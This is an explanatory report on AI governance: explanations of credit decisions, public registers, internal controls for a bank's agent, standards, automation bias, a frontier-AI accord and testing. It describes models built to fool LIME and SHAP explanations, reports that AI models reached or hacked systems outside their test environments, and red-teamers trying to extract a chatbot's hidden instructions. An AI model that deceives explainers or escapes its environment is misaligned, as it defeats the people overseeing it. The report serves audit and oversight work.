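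Experiments disagree about whether labels change what people believe. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, tested nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate and were less willing to share them. The drop was about a third as large as the drop from a "false" label, and it affected both true and false headlines. Many participants seem to have assumed that AI had written the whole article without supervision.

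Gallegos and colleagues (2025) found no such effect in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy, which moved opinions by almost ten percentage points on average. Most participants believed the labels, but the labels did not significantly affect how far participants changed their minds or how accurate they thought the message was.

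One possible reason for the difference is that a headline gives readers little to judge except its source, while an argument can persuade on its merits. Neither study tested realistic video. Together they suggest that labels do little to protect people against persuasion and can unfairly discredit accurate work. This fits the code's limited aim of using labels to show where content came from, not whether it is trustworthy. When labelling is patchy, viewers who are used to seeing labels could also mistake an unlabelled fake for a real recording.

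### Explaining a refused loan

People who receive a refusal usually want to know why, and what they could do about it. The two questions can have different answers, as a simple loan model shows. Suppose a lender scores applicants with this formula, in which income and debts are in thousands:

score = 540 + (3 × income) − (5 × debts) + (10 × years in current job)

The lender approves anyone who scores at least 600. An applicant with an income of 30,000, debts of 12,000 and two years in her job scores 540 + 90 − 60 + 20 = 590, so the lender refuses her.

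In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main rule, Regulation B, entitle an applicant who is denied credit to the specific principal reasons for the denial. The lender cannot simply say, "You failed to achieve a qualifying score." But it could lawfully list "income" and "debts", because the official commentary on the rule does not require it to describe how or why a factor counted against her. The applicant would learn what to check for errors, but not how close she had come to qualifying.

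A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision. Here, the lender would have approved her if her debts had been 2,000 lower, since that adds ten points. This gives her something to aim for, but another year in the job or about 3,300 more in income would also have been enough. The lender chooses which of these true counterfactuals to mention, and one that suits one applicant may be useless to another. If a more complex model also counted savings, using them to pay off the debt might not raise her score as much as expected.

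A feature-importance score divides the result among the factors. It needs a point of comparison, and the choice can change the answer:

| Factor | This applicant | Average of all applicants | Points lost by comparison | Average of narrowly approved applicants | Points lost by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30,000 | 40,000 | 30 | 31,000 | 3 |
| Debts | 12,000 | 8,000 | 20 | 9,000 | 15 |
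| Years in job | 2 | 3 | 10 | 2.5 | 5 |

Her income is the main problem when she is compared with all applicants, but when she is compared with people who narrowly passed, the main problem is her debts and income matters least. Both columns are arithmetically correct, and the commentary on Regulation B allows either comparison for selecting reasons. An importance score is therefore hard to interpret without its point of comparison, and neither column shows how much she would need to change.

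European law leans towards counterfactual explanations. A mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that giving her a complex formula would not be an adequate explanation, but suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be.

All of these explanations are true to the formula above because anyone can read it. Many lenders use models too complex to read, and then an explanation can be plausible and still false. Suppose the real model has also learned to deduct 40 points from people in certain postcodes. The lender can't see this, so it fits the simple formula to the model's past decisions and takes its reasons from the formula. The formula may agree with the model in 95 cases out of 100 and still give the wrong reasons for our applicant, who lives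 in one of those postcodes and would have passed without the deduction. Her letter lists her income and debts. Her income is modest and her debts are fairly high, so she has no cause to doubt the letter. She pays off 2,000 of her debt, and the lender refuses her again.

A lender could also arrange this on purpose. LIME and SHAP, two popular ways to calculate feature importance, feed a model many altered versions of an application and measure how the output changes. Many of these versions don't resemble real applications. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built models that detected these artificial inputs and applied a harmless rule to them, but decided real cases by a sensitive trait such as race or gender. The explanations often pointed to the harmless factor. Reasons written by a language model are no more reliable, as Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests showed.

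The best protection is to test the explanation on the model that made the decision. If the lender's letter promises approval with debts of 10,000, the lender can enter that figure, rerun the application and see whether the decision changes. This takes little effort and doesn't require access to the model's internals, so counterfactuals are easier to verify than importance scores. The test would show that the promise in the postcode example is false, but someone would also have to vary the postcode to find the real cause. The result applies only to the version of the model tested, so an applicant who returns a year later may face different rules.

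### Public registers

People receive an explanation only after a decision, whereas a public register can help residents ask questions before a system has harmed anyone, if it lists the system. Britain, the US federal government and New York City have taken different approaches to registers.

Britain publishes a separate record for each tool under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which has been compulsory for central government departments since 2024. The standard covers tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions that affect them. A record names the responsible team and describes why the department uses the tool, how it fits into the decision, what data it uses and its risks. A resident can see, for instance, whether an official makes the final decision. But departments were slow to comply. The Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs that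 examines government spending, reported in March 2025 that only 33 records had appeared by that January.

US federal agencies publish annual inventories that cover many more AI uses in much shorter entries. The combined inventory for 2024 listed over 1,700 uses, though it left out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. A reader can see roughly where the government uses AI but often learns little about any one system. In 2023, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, checked the inventories of 20 agencies and found 15 incomplete or inaccurate. The longer American list does not prove better coverage, since nobody knows how many uses either country has missed.

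New York City's Local Law 35 requires an annual report on the algorithmic tools that city agencies use. Outside auditors have twice examined how the city governs these tools. In 2023 the state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, examined a sample of agencies, including the police and the departments responsible for schools, buildings and child welfare, and found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to AI governance.

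His follow-up in August 2026 found that, as of April, the city had only partially implemented his recommendations. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* reports that the city had defined AI, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI, set up a steering committee and begun to assess the risks of its tools. But it relied on agencies to report their own AI systems, and some risk assessments took place on a "consultative or voluntary basis". The city still had no complete inventory, no consistent standards across agencies and no formal process for handling public concerns.

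A spokesperson for the city's Office of Technology and Innovation replied that the office was reviewing the recommendations and that the latest annual report, published in March, listed a record number of tools. This doesn't answer the criticism, because the number would rise if agencies reported more thoroughly or if they used more AI and still left out half of it. To find out which happened, a reviewer independent of the agencies would have to compare the report with purchasing records and software accounts, then visit a sample of agencies to look for tools that those records don't show. This would also test the internal inventories that agencies use to compile their reports.

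New York City may soon have a body that could do this. Laws passed in 2025 require the city to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to analyse agencies' tools, evaluate their risks and set up a process for public complaints. The office was due by June 2026. City Hall told City & State over the summer that the work was moving ahead and the budget included six positions, but it had announced nothing further about the office's plans.

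## Internal controls and how an organisation sets them up

New York City's list of algorithmic tools was incomplete partly because the city relied on its agencies to report their own. A company faces the same problem internally, since it cannot control an AI system that nobody has listed. Setting up controls therefore starts with an inventory. The organisation then usually names an owner for each system, ranks the systems by risk, assesses their effects on people, chooses controls, sets approval points, trains staff, controls changes, keeps records and reviews the results, in that order.

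Suppose a bank wants to put a customer-service agent into its mobile app. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through other software, with little or no human approval of each step. This one will answer questions, refund fees, change customers' contact details and draft new repayment plans for customers who are behind on their loans. It will run on a rented language model, and the bank expects about 10,000 conversations a week.

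### From inventory to impact assessment

The bank can begin by asking each department what AI it uses, but people forget tools or don't realise that a product contains AI. It will find more by checking purchase records, expense claims and sign-in logs, including AI features that suppliers have added to software the bank already had. Each entry in the inventory should record what the system does, who supplies it, which version is running, what data it can read and what it can change. What it can change matters most for an agent. An agent that can only read an account may still mislead a customer, but the harm could be greater if it can change the phone number on the account, because a thief could use that to take the account over.

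Each system then needs an owner, preferably a person rather than a committee. Corporate Compliance Insights' *Responsible AI governance starts with ownership*, an opinion piece by a former Microsoft employee, argues that success depends more on ownership than on having the right framework on paper. The head of customer service is a better owner for the bank's agent than the technology department that will install it, because she benefits from the savings and would otherwise have little reason to care about the risks. She needs the authority to switch the agent off and a budget to repair it.

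An organisation ranks its systems by risk to decide how much work to put into controlling each one. Many organisations score likelihood and severity from one to five and multiply them, but the result can mislead. If the agent often gets branch opening hours wrong, the bank might score that 5 × 1 = 5. If it very rarely gives a criminal control of an account, the score is 1 × 5 = 5. The two risks need very different controls, so the bank should look at severity before the combined score. It should also rank the agent's tasks separately, because a wrong repayment plan can do far more damage than a wrong opening time.

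An impact assessment examines what a system could do to people, including people who never use it, whereas a company's ordinary risk assessment mostly concerns harm to the company. The international standard ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on carrying one out. The assessor describes the system and its intended uses, its data, its model and the setting it will run in. The assessor then identifies the people it could affect, the benefits and harms they could reasonably expect, including harms from foreseeable misuse, and measures to reduce the harms. The standard also recommends that organisations decide in advance which uses are sensitive enough to need closer scrutiny, and that they repeat the assessment when the system changes.

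A useful assessment for the bank would be more specific than "customers may receive incorrect information". It might consider a woman who has left an abusive partner. He knows her date of birth and her mother's maiden name, and still has a tablet that receives her text messages. An identity check that relies on those facts or on a code sent by text would let him find or change her new address. The bank would probably miss this if it considered only its own fraud losses. Using ISO/IEC 42005 makes the bank more likely to find such risks, but the standard provides guidance rather than requirements and does not define how much harm is acceptable.

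### Controls that prevent, detect and correct

A preventive control stops a failure before it happens, a detective control finds one that has happened, and a corrective control limits or repairs the damage. An organisation needs all three because preventive controls never stop every failure, and detecting a failure is of little use if nobody can act on it.

A policy is different from a control that enforces it. Suppose the bank's policy limits the agent's refunds to £50 per customer per month. The bank could only publish the policy. It could also add the limit to the agent's instructions, which would usually work, but a persistent customer might talk the agent out of it. Earlier tests on Japanese CVs showed how far a model's behaviour can depart from an explicit instruction. Or the bank could program its payment software to reject any refund that would exceed the limit. The limit then holds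 whatever a customer persuades the agent to do, as long as the agent has no other way to make payments.

The table lists six controls for the agent. The costs are rough estimates for an imaginary bank that already has a fraud team and a call centre.

| Control | Failure it addresses | Owner | Record it leaves | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment software rejects refunds above £50 per customer per month | A customer tricks the agent, or the agent misreads the fee rules | Head of payments | Every refund and every rejected attempt | About two weeks of a developer's time |
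| Customer passes a fresh identity check in the app before any change of contact details | An impostor takes over an account | Head of fraud | Time, method and result of each check | Low if the app already has such checks; some customers will give up and phone |
| A lending specialist approves every repayment plan | The agent offers a plan that the customer can't afford | Head of lending | The specialist's own view, the agent's draft, the decision and the reasons | 50 hours a week for 300 plans at ten minutes each |
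| Staff read 200 random conversations a week against a checklist | The agent gives wrong answers that customers don't notice | Service quality manager | Completed checklists and a count of errors | 20 hours a week at six minutes each |
| The bank reruns a fixed set of test conversations before any change goes live | A new model or instruction alters the agent's behaviour | Head of customer service | Version, test results and the name of whoever approved the change | Two weeks to write the tests, then about a day per change |
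| Staff can switch the agent off, trace affected customers and repay them | A fault continues, or its victims get nothing | Head of customer service | Time of the shutdown, list of customers, payments made | Two drills a year, plus enough call-centre staff to take over |

The refund limit, the identity check, the specialist's approval and the rerun tests are preventive controls. The weekly sample is detective. The shutdown procedure is corrective and may well be the most expensive, because a bank that has dismissed most of its call-centre staff to pay for the agent cannot easily switch the agent off.

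The bank can also estimate each control's weaknesses. If one conversation in a hundred contains a serious mistake, a random sample of 200 has an 87% chance of including at least one. If the rate is one in a thousand, which still means ten customers a week, the chance is only 18%. The bank can therefore use the sample to check for common mistakes, but it needs a limit in the software to guard against rare disasters.

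Organisations can base their controls on an existing catalogue. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), for instance, explains how organisations that use other companies' AI can implement a catalogue of controls covering 18 domains. A catalogue helps an organisation notice gaps, but it also makes it tempting to adopt every control, including some that address no failure anyone can name. Those controls tend to produce paperwork that staff learn to ignore.

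### Approval, training, changes, records and review

An approval point is a moment when a named person can refuse to let the project continue. The bank might set one before it signs the contract, before a pilot with a few hundred customers, before full release and whenever the agent gains a new power. It should write down the conditions for approval beforehand, because a manager will be inclined to accept a 4% error rate once the launch date has been advertised. The bank can also grant powers gradually, letting the agent answer questions first and make refunds only after its answers have met the agreed standard.

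Training should fit the job, because a general course on the benefits and risks of AI does not teach staff what their roles require. Call-centre staff need to know what the agent can do and how to take over a conversation, and lending specialists need practice in finding bad repayment plans.

Change control ensures that the agent in use is the one the bank approved. New instructions, a new source of data or a new permission can change the agent's behaviour as much as a new model can, so the bank should rerun its tests for any of these changes. Its contract should require the supplier to give notice before replacing the model, and to let the bank keep the old version until it has finished testing the new one.

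Records should let someone who was not involved reconstruct which version was running, who approved it, what evidence they had and what they decided. The bank also needs logs and alerts from the agent's daily work.

At a review, the owner checks whether the controls still suit the system. The bank should hold reviews on a fixed schedule and after any serious incident. The owner should look closely at any control that has never stopped anything, because the failure may be rare or someone may have disconnected the control. The bank should also remove controls that no longer address a real failure, since unnecessary approvals leave less time for the ones that matter.

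### ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

Two templates published in 2023 cover most of these steps. One is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles, records and reviews an organisation uses to direct its work on AI. The other is the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

The main part of ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements that an organisation must meet in full if it wants to claim conformity. It must:

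- decide which activities the management system covers, and whose needs and expectations matter;
- secure the commitment of senior management, adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities;
- assess risks, choose how to treat them, assess impacts on individuals and society, and set objectives;
- provide resources, competent staff and controlled documents;
- carry out its plans, and repeat the assessments at planned intervals or when significant changes occur;
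- measure its performance, conduct internal audits and have senior management review the results;
- correct failures to meet the requirements and deal with their causes.

An annex then lists 38 controls in nine groups.

| Subject | Number | What the controls cover |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | An AI policy, its fit with other policies, its regular review |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Roles and responsibilities, a way for staff to report concerns |
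| Resources | 5 | A record of the resources each system needs, with details of data, tools, computing and human skills |
| Impact assessment | 4 | A process, its documentation, effects on individuals and groups, effects on society |
| Life cycle | 9 | Objectives for responsible development, development processes, requirements, design records, testing, deployment, operation and monitoring, technical documentation, event logs |
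| Data | 5 | Management, acquisition, quality, origin and preparation |
| Information for others | 4 | User documentation, a way for outsiders to report harm, communication about incidents, other reporting duties |
| Use | 3 | Processes for responsible use, objectives for responsible use, keeping to the intended use |
| Suppliers and customers | 3 | Division of responsibilities, supplier management, customers' needs |

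An organisation need not adopt all 38 controls. It decides which controls it needs to address its risks, then checks the list for any it has missed. It records its choices in a "statement of applicability", with a reason for each inclusion or exclusion. The bank might exclude some controls on preparing training data because it rents its model, but it would struggle to justify excluding event logs.

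The standard leaves the most difficult decisions to the organisation. Its testing control requires the bank to define its tests and criteria but doesn't set a pass mark. The bank could adopt a lax error rate, document it thoroughly and still conform. It could also limit the management system to one department and leave out a riskier system in another. Certification bodies certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, so a buyer who sees a certificate should ask for its scope and the statement of applicability.

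NIST's framework is voluntary and free. Its 2023 version has 72 outcomes in four groups, which NIST calls functions:

- **Govern** covers policies, responsibilities, training, the inventory, suppliers and an organisation's attitude to risk. It supports the other three functions.
- **Map** establishes the setting: what the system is for, who will use it, whom it could affect and what could go wrong. The case of the woman and her former partner belongs here.
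- **Measure** covers the choice of tests and measures, and their use to judge whether a system is reliable, safe, secure, fair, explainable and respectful of privacy.
- **Manage** covers decisions based on the results, including whether to proceed at all, which risks to treat first and how to switch off a system that misbehaves.

The main difference is that ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an organisation, while NIST's framework describes outcomes worth achieving and lets each organisation choose among them. An auditor can therefore find that a bank has failed to meet ISO/IEC 42001, for example because senior management never held a review, but a bank cannot fail NIST's framework in this way. NIST's framework gives more help with the system itself, and its companion playbook suggests actions for each outcome. A bank could sensibly use NIST's framework to analyse the agent and ISO/IEC 42001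 to make sure that staff keep doing the analysis.

NIST explicitly declines to prescribe a risk tolerance, so the bank can't use either template to decide whether £50 is the right limit on refunds. This is reasonable for documents meant to suit both hospitals and toy shops, but it means that people can infer little about how safe a particular system is from an organisation's claim to follow NIST or conform to ISO/IEC 42001.

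### When human review works

One of the bank's six controls depends on a person noticing when the agent's proposal is wrong. The hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues gave reason to doubt this control, because participants largely followed biased recommendations. Medical studies can test this more strictly, because researchers can compare doctors' answers with a known diagnosis.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from a language model. One group received sound advice throughout, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.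 The doctors with sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with partly faulty advice scored 73.3%. If the whole difference came from the three faulty cases, the errors lowered scores on those cases by about 23 points. The trial was small and used written cases rather than patients, but it suggests that training alone doesn't protect people against plausible mistakes.

Experience helps reviewers catch an AI's mistakes, but even very experienced reviewers miss many of them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right only 20% of the time and very experienced ones 46%. A bank that has its newest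 recruits review repayment plans because the work looks routine should expect them to miss more errors than experienced staff would.

Several changes seem to make review work better.

The reviewer can reach her own view before she sees the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this design and others that force people to think, such as making them wait for the AI's suggestion. People accepted wrong suggestions less often than when they received a suggestion with an explanation. They also tended to dislike the designs that helped most, so a bank that chooses its review screen by staff satisfaction may choose a bad one. The Danish recruiters who did best read the AI's recommendations first and then searched for themselves, which suggests that working independently matters more than whether that work comes before or after seeing the AI's answer.

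The reviewer should also be good at the task. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. Human review is therefore best suited to decisions where people have information the system lacks. For example, a lending specialist may learn from a phone call that a customer is about to lose his job. She is unlikely to improve on the agent's arithmetic, which a calculator would check better.

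Finally, reviewers need to see enough errors to stay alert. If 2% of the agent's 300 weekly plans are bad, a specialist who approves every plan unread will still be right 98% of the time, so her record won't reveal the problem. The bank can plant bad plans in her queue, as in the CV example, and withdraw them before they reach customers. It should also stop managers who judge specialists by speed from cutting the ten minutes set aside for each plan.

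A case from drug manufacturing shows what can happen without review, and why requiring review may not be enough. In October 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. According to the FDA's warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the company had used AI agents to write its drug specifications, procedures and master production records. Nobody had properly checked that these documents were accurate and complied with the rules, which the FDA cited as a violation. The company had also distributed drugs without first validating its manufacturing process, which means showing that the process reliably produces what it should. When the inspectors pointed this out, the owner said she had not known about the requirement because the AI agent never told her.

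If the company resumes production, the letter allows it to use AI for such work, but an authorised member of its quality unit must review and clear the output. That review would help catch false statements in a document. It might not have revealed the need for process validation, because the agent hadn't mentioned the requirement and the owner didn't know to look for it. To find an omission, a reviewer has to compare the document with something the AI did not write, in this case the regulations. The FDA also advises the company to hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation, which addresses the lack of knowledge more directly.

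Not all of the failures at Purolea came from the AI. The inspector also found insects and filth, and the company released products without testing them for microbes. A careful manufacturer would have caught the agent's omission, and carelessness could have led to the same mistake without AI. NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) reports that this was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI. Manufacturing Chemist's *FDA issues first cGMP warning letter citing AI misuse in pharmaceutical manufacturing* describes the letter as probably the first to name misuse of AI as a manufacturing violation in its own right. The law requires the manufacturer to know the rules, whether or not its software mentions them.

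### Separating those who run, check and oversee controls

The head of customer service owns the bank's agent, and her bonus may depend on how many calls it handles, so she shouldn't be the only judge of whether its controls work. Large companies usually deal with this conflict by dividing the work among three groups, which internal auditors call the three lines model. Managers run the controls as part of their ordinary jobs. A risk or compliance department sets common rules and challenges the managers. Internal auditors test whether both groups have done their work, and report to the board of directors rather than to the executives whose departments they examine. The board oversees all three groups and can make the chief executive act.

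The people who check the controls separately also need some power to get problems fixed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times investigation which found that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began to hack outside systems. Staff had raised the problem but had no way to make anyone fix it. A direct route to the board is meant to provide one. A small firm can't afford three departments, but it can ask someone from another team to check the controls and an outside accountant to review them once a year.

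On 29 September 2026 six companies promised to adopt a version of this structure for frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day, by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump signed it too, alongside the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects the accord's wording to recent disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached systems outside their test environments. The accord gave no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some on 3 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

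| Layer in the accord | Who would do this at the bank | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) and stop them from hacking other systems | Head of customer service and the other control owners | Timetable by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that makes sure the controls work and problems get fixed | Risk department and internal auditors | Team in place by 31 December 2026 |
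| An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work | An outside firm | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing the work |
| An independent board committee that receives reports from all of them | Board audit or risk committee | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord merges the risk department and internal audit into one team. This could be a weakness, because a team that must both check the controls and make sure problems are fixed may end up judging its own work. The external auditor compensates for this if it has enough access.

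In the text reproduced in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the signatories argue that each company is responsible for developing its technology safely, and that the four layers together will give companies, customers and the public confidence that it works as intended. They also accept that it may make sense to turn the measures into law later. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that the accord was a start and not the only thing the companies would ever do (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump added that the models are too complex for outsiders to examine easily. There is also a practical argument for the accord, since Congress has not agreed on a law and companies can set up teams and committees without one. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*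 (2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono calls the accord a positive step in many ways, though one that leaves questions unanswered.

Critics reply that nobody can make the companies keep their word. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes that the White House announced no means of enforcement. He also cites Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who argues that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The objection is fair, but public promises can have legal consequences. California's suit against OpenAI alleges that the company's safety promises were deceptive, and if a signatory ignored the accord, plaintiffs in a similar suit could use that as evidence.

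Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also sets no qualifications for independent auditors, doesn't define independence and has no rules on conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls, exclude the main risks from the audit's scope and receive a favourable report. It would have kept the same commitment as a developer that commissioned a thorough audit. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, and reports that state what the assessor left out. Her firm sells AI assurance and would probably gain from such rules, but the gaps she describes are clear from the accord's wording.

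The December deadlines do not fill this gap. In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agree to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Under the September text, the auditor was instead to assess whether the companies' own monitoring works. An auditor that does the monitoring can't give an independent opinion on it. The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because the deadline for hiring an auditor is a month before the one for the minimum standards that the controls must meet. The companies will write those standards themselves, so an auditor who wants demanding criteria should insist on them before signing the contract.

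## Testing AI systems, testing controls, and safety cases

Six AI companies have promised to hire outside auditors, who are supposed to assess whether the companies' controls work. That is a separate question from whether the models behave acceptably. For example, the bank's customer-service agent might draft good repayment plans that specialists approve without reading, and nobody would notice the lack of review until the agent got worse. The agent might also draft many bad plans that the specialists catch.

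*AI Assurance strategies for black box models*, a Compact article for IT auditors, distinguishes testing controls from testing the AI system itself, using the example of a fictional lender whose app scores loan applicants. In what the article calls qualitative testing, the auditor examines how the lender manages its data, model updates and human oversight. In quantitative testing, the auditor feeds difficult applications into the app and measures how it responds. The labels are slightly misleading, because qualitative testing can also involve counting, as when an auditor samples human approvals. The lender needs both kinds of test because a careful process can still produce a biased model, and a model that performs well when tested may later go unmonitored.

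Together, the two results suggest how many bad plans reach customers. If 2% of the agent's 300 weekly repayment plans are bad and the specialists catch 80% of those, about one bad plan a week gets through. The true number could be higher, since specialists are most likely to miss the mistakes that look most plausible.

### Testing what the system does

In 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit owned by a Singaporean government agency, matched 17 organisations that had built or used generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The applications included an airport chatbot, a hospital tool that summarised medical reports and an assistant that drafted emails for a bank's wealth managers. The foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes how the firms tested the applications.

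Some firms in the pilot used benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with answers or marking criteria that the tester settles in advance, so anyone can compare one system with another. Firms rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to look for offensive or harmful content in public-facing applications. A public benchmark could show our bank whether its agent insults people, but not whether it quotes the right overdraft fee.

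Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail. Red-teamers adapt their attacks to the system's responses, sometimes over several turns of conversation with a chatbot. One firm, Vulcan, tried to make a manufacturer's internal chatbot reveal confidential designs and its own hidden instructions. Another, Advai, studied how each step of a fact-checking service passed work to the next, and used what it learned to improve its attacks. Although a successful attack proves that a weakness exists, a failed one may mean only that the tester ran out of time or ideas. A red-team report is therefore hard to interpret unless it states the testers' skills, hours and access. The success rate also doesn't predict how often ordinary customers will encounter the problem, because testers concentrate on requests that customers seldom make.

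A trial in the intended setting runs the system with the data, software and people it will work with. The firm Softserve used past patient records to test the summaries at Changi General Hospital. Our bank could replay last year's enquiries, then have the agent draft replies for staff to check, and then release it to a few hundred customers. Trials like these can catch problems that depend on context, such as the hiring bias that appeared only when Karvonen and Marks added details about the employer. However, they are slow, and mistakes in a live pilot affect real customers. They also contain few unusual cases. To fill that gap at Changi Airport, the firm Guardrails AI worked with airport staff to invent types of traveller, then generated large numbers of questions those travellers might ask.

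Testers of 13 of the 17 applications reported difficulty finding suitable test cases, the most common problem. Even the hospital's existing records needed new annotations before software could use them for marking.

Deciding what counts as a failure was also hard. Many tools measure "faithfulness", meaning how well an answer fits the documents the system was given. Some versions require the documents to support the answer, while others only require that they don't contradict it. If our agent invents a Saturday closing time that the bank's documents don't mention, the answer fails the stricter version but passes the looser one. A general score for summaries has a similar weakness because it may give every fact equal weight. A summary of a colonoscopy report could score well while omitting the number of polyps, even when that is the one fact the doctor must have.

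At the hospital, Softserve checked the tool's final recommendation and also compared the facts it had extracted against a doctor's own list. It then ran those facts through the decision tree in the standard medical guideline. If a recommendation is wrong, these two checks help show whether the tool misread the report or misapplied the guideline. They needed only ordinary scripts, not another AI model.

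Many of the exercises took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, which an ordinary organisation could manage. The pilot can't show how well the applications performed, because the organisers chose not to ask for the results. Most testers also used their own proprietary platforms, and some were reluctant to publish their methods, so outsiders would find it difficult to repeat the work. The pilot led to a voluntary "starter kit" for businesses that want to test generative AI, according to *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*, from Singapore's Economic Development Board.

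### Testing whether a control works

None of these methods would show that the bank's specialists read the repayment plans. Financial auditors have a settled way to test controls of that kind. They examine the control's design, then its implementation, and then its operating effectiveness, which means whether it worked throughout a period. For the rule that a lending specialist must approve every repayment plan, the steps might go like this:

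| Step | Question | What the auditor does | What could turn up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Would the control catch bad plans if everyone followed it? | Reads the procedure and interviews specialists | Specialists see the agent's summary but not the customer's account |
| Implementation | Has the bank put the control in place? | Follows one plan from the conversation to the approval | The software sends plans for small debts straight to customers |
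| Operating effectiveness | Did the control work throughout the six months? | Examines plans from the whole period, including holidays and busy weeks | In August, specialists approved plans after 20 seconds each |

This order saves effort because sampling six months of approvals is pointless if specialists never had the information they needed. How thoroughly an auditor carries out the final step depends partly on how much confidence the client has asked for.

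The simplest way to test operating effectiveness is inspection. The auditor samples the roughly 7,800 plans from the six months and checks that each sampled plan has a specialist's decision, reasons and a plausible time. This can expose missing approvals, but the records can look complete even if a specialist approves every plan without reading it.

In re-performance, the auditor repeats the control by having a second specialist assess the same customers from the original data, without seeing the first specialist's decisions. The auditor then compares the two sets of decisions. Competent specialists can disagree about what a family can afford, so before the work begins, the auditor needs a rule for settling disagreements.

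Even re-performance reveals little about how well specialists catch bad plans if bad plans are rare. At a rate of 2%, a sample of 59 ordinary plans contains about one bad plan. The auditor can get much better evidence by planting 59 bad plans in the queue and counting how many the specialists stop. The planted errors should resemble the agent's real ones, because catching an obvious error, such as a plan that asks a pensioner to repay £9,000 a month, proves very little.

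Controls in software are easier to test. To check the £50 limit on refunds, the auditor can attempt a refund of £51, confirm that nobody has changed the code since, and add up each customer's refunds for each month. The auditor does not need to sample, provided the log covers every way the agent could make a payment.

### How many trials are enough

The same arithmetic applies to systems and controls. A trial of a system might be one conversation, while a trial of a control is one occasion when the control should act.

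Suppose failures occur at rate *p*. The chance that one trial goes well is 1 − *p*. If the trials are independent, the chance that *n* of them all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With a failure rate of 5% and 59 trials, 0.95^59 is about 0.049, which leaves a 95% chance of seeing a failure. The number of trials grows quickly as failures become rarer:

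| Failure rate | Trials needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure | Failures per week in the bank's 10,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 500 |
| 1% | 299 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1 |

The formula also gives an upper limit on the failure rate when a test produces no failures. If 300 trials produce none, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, because a higher rate would probably have caused at least one failure. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after *n* trials without a failure is 3 divided by *n*. Likewise, if the specialists stop all 59 planted plans, they probably miss fewer than 5% of errors of that kind.

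One failure in 300 trials puts the upper limit at about 1.6%, and the tester would need 473 trials with no more than one failure to get back below 1%. She should fix the number of trials and the pass mark beforehand, or she could keep adding trials until the result looked good.

Most testers in the Singapore pilot used a few hundred cases, although two used tens or even hundreds of thousands. Even if a few hundred test conversations passed without a failure, the bank could still have nearly 100 failures a week at its volume. That may be acceptable if the failures are wrong opening hours, but not if they involve unaffordable loans.

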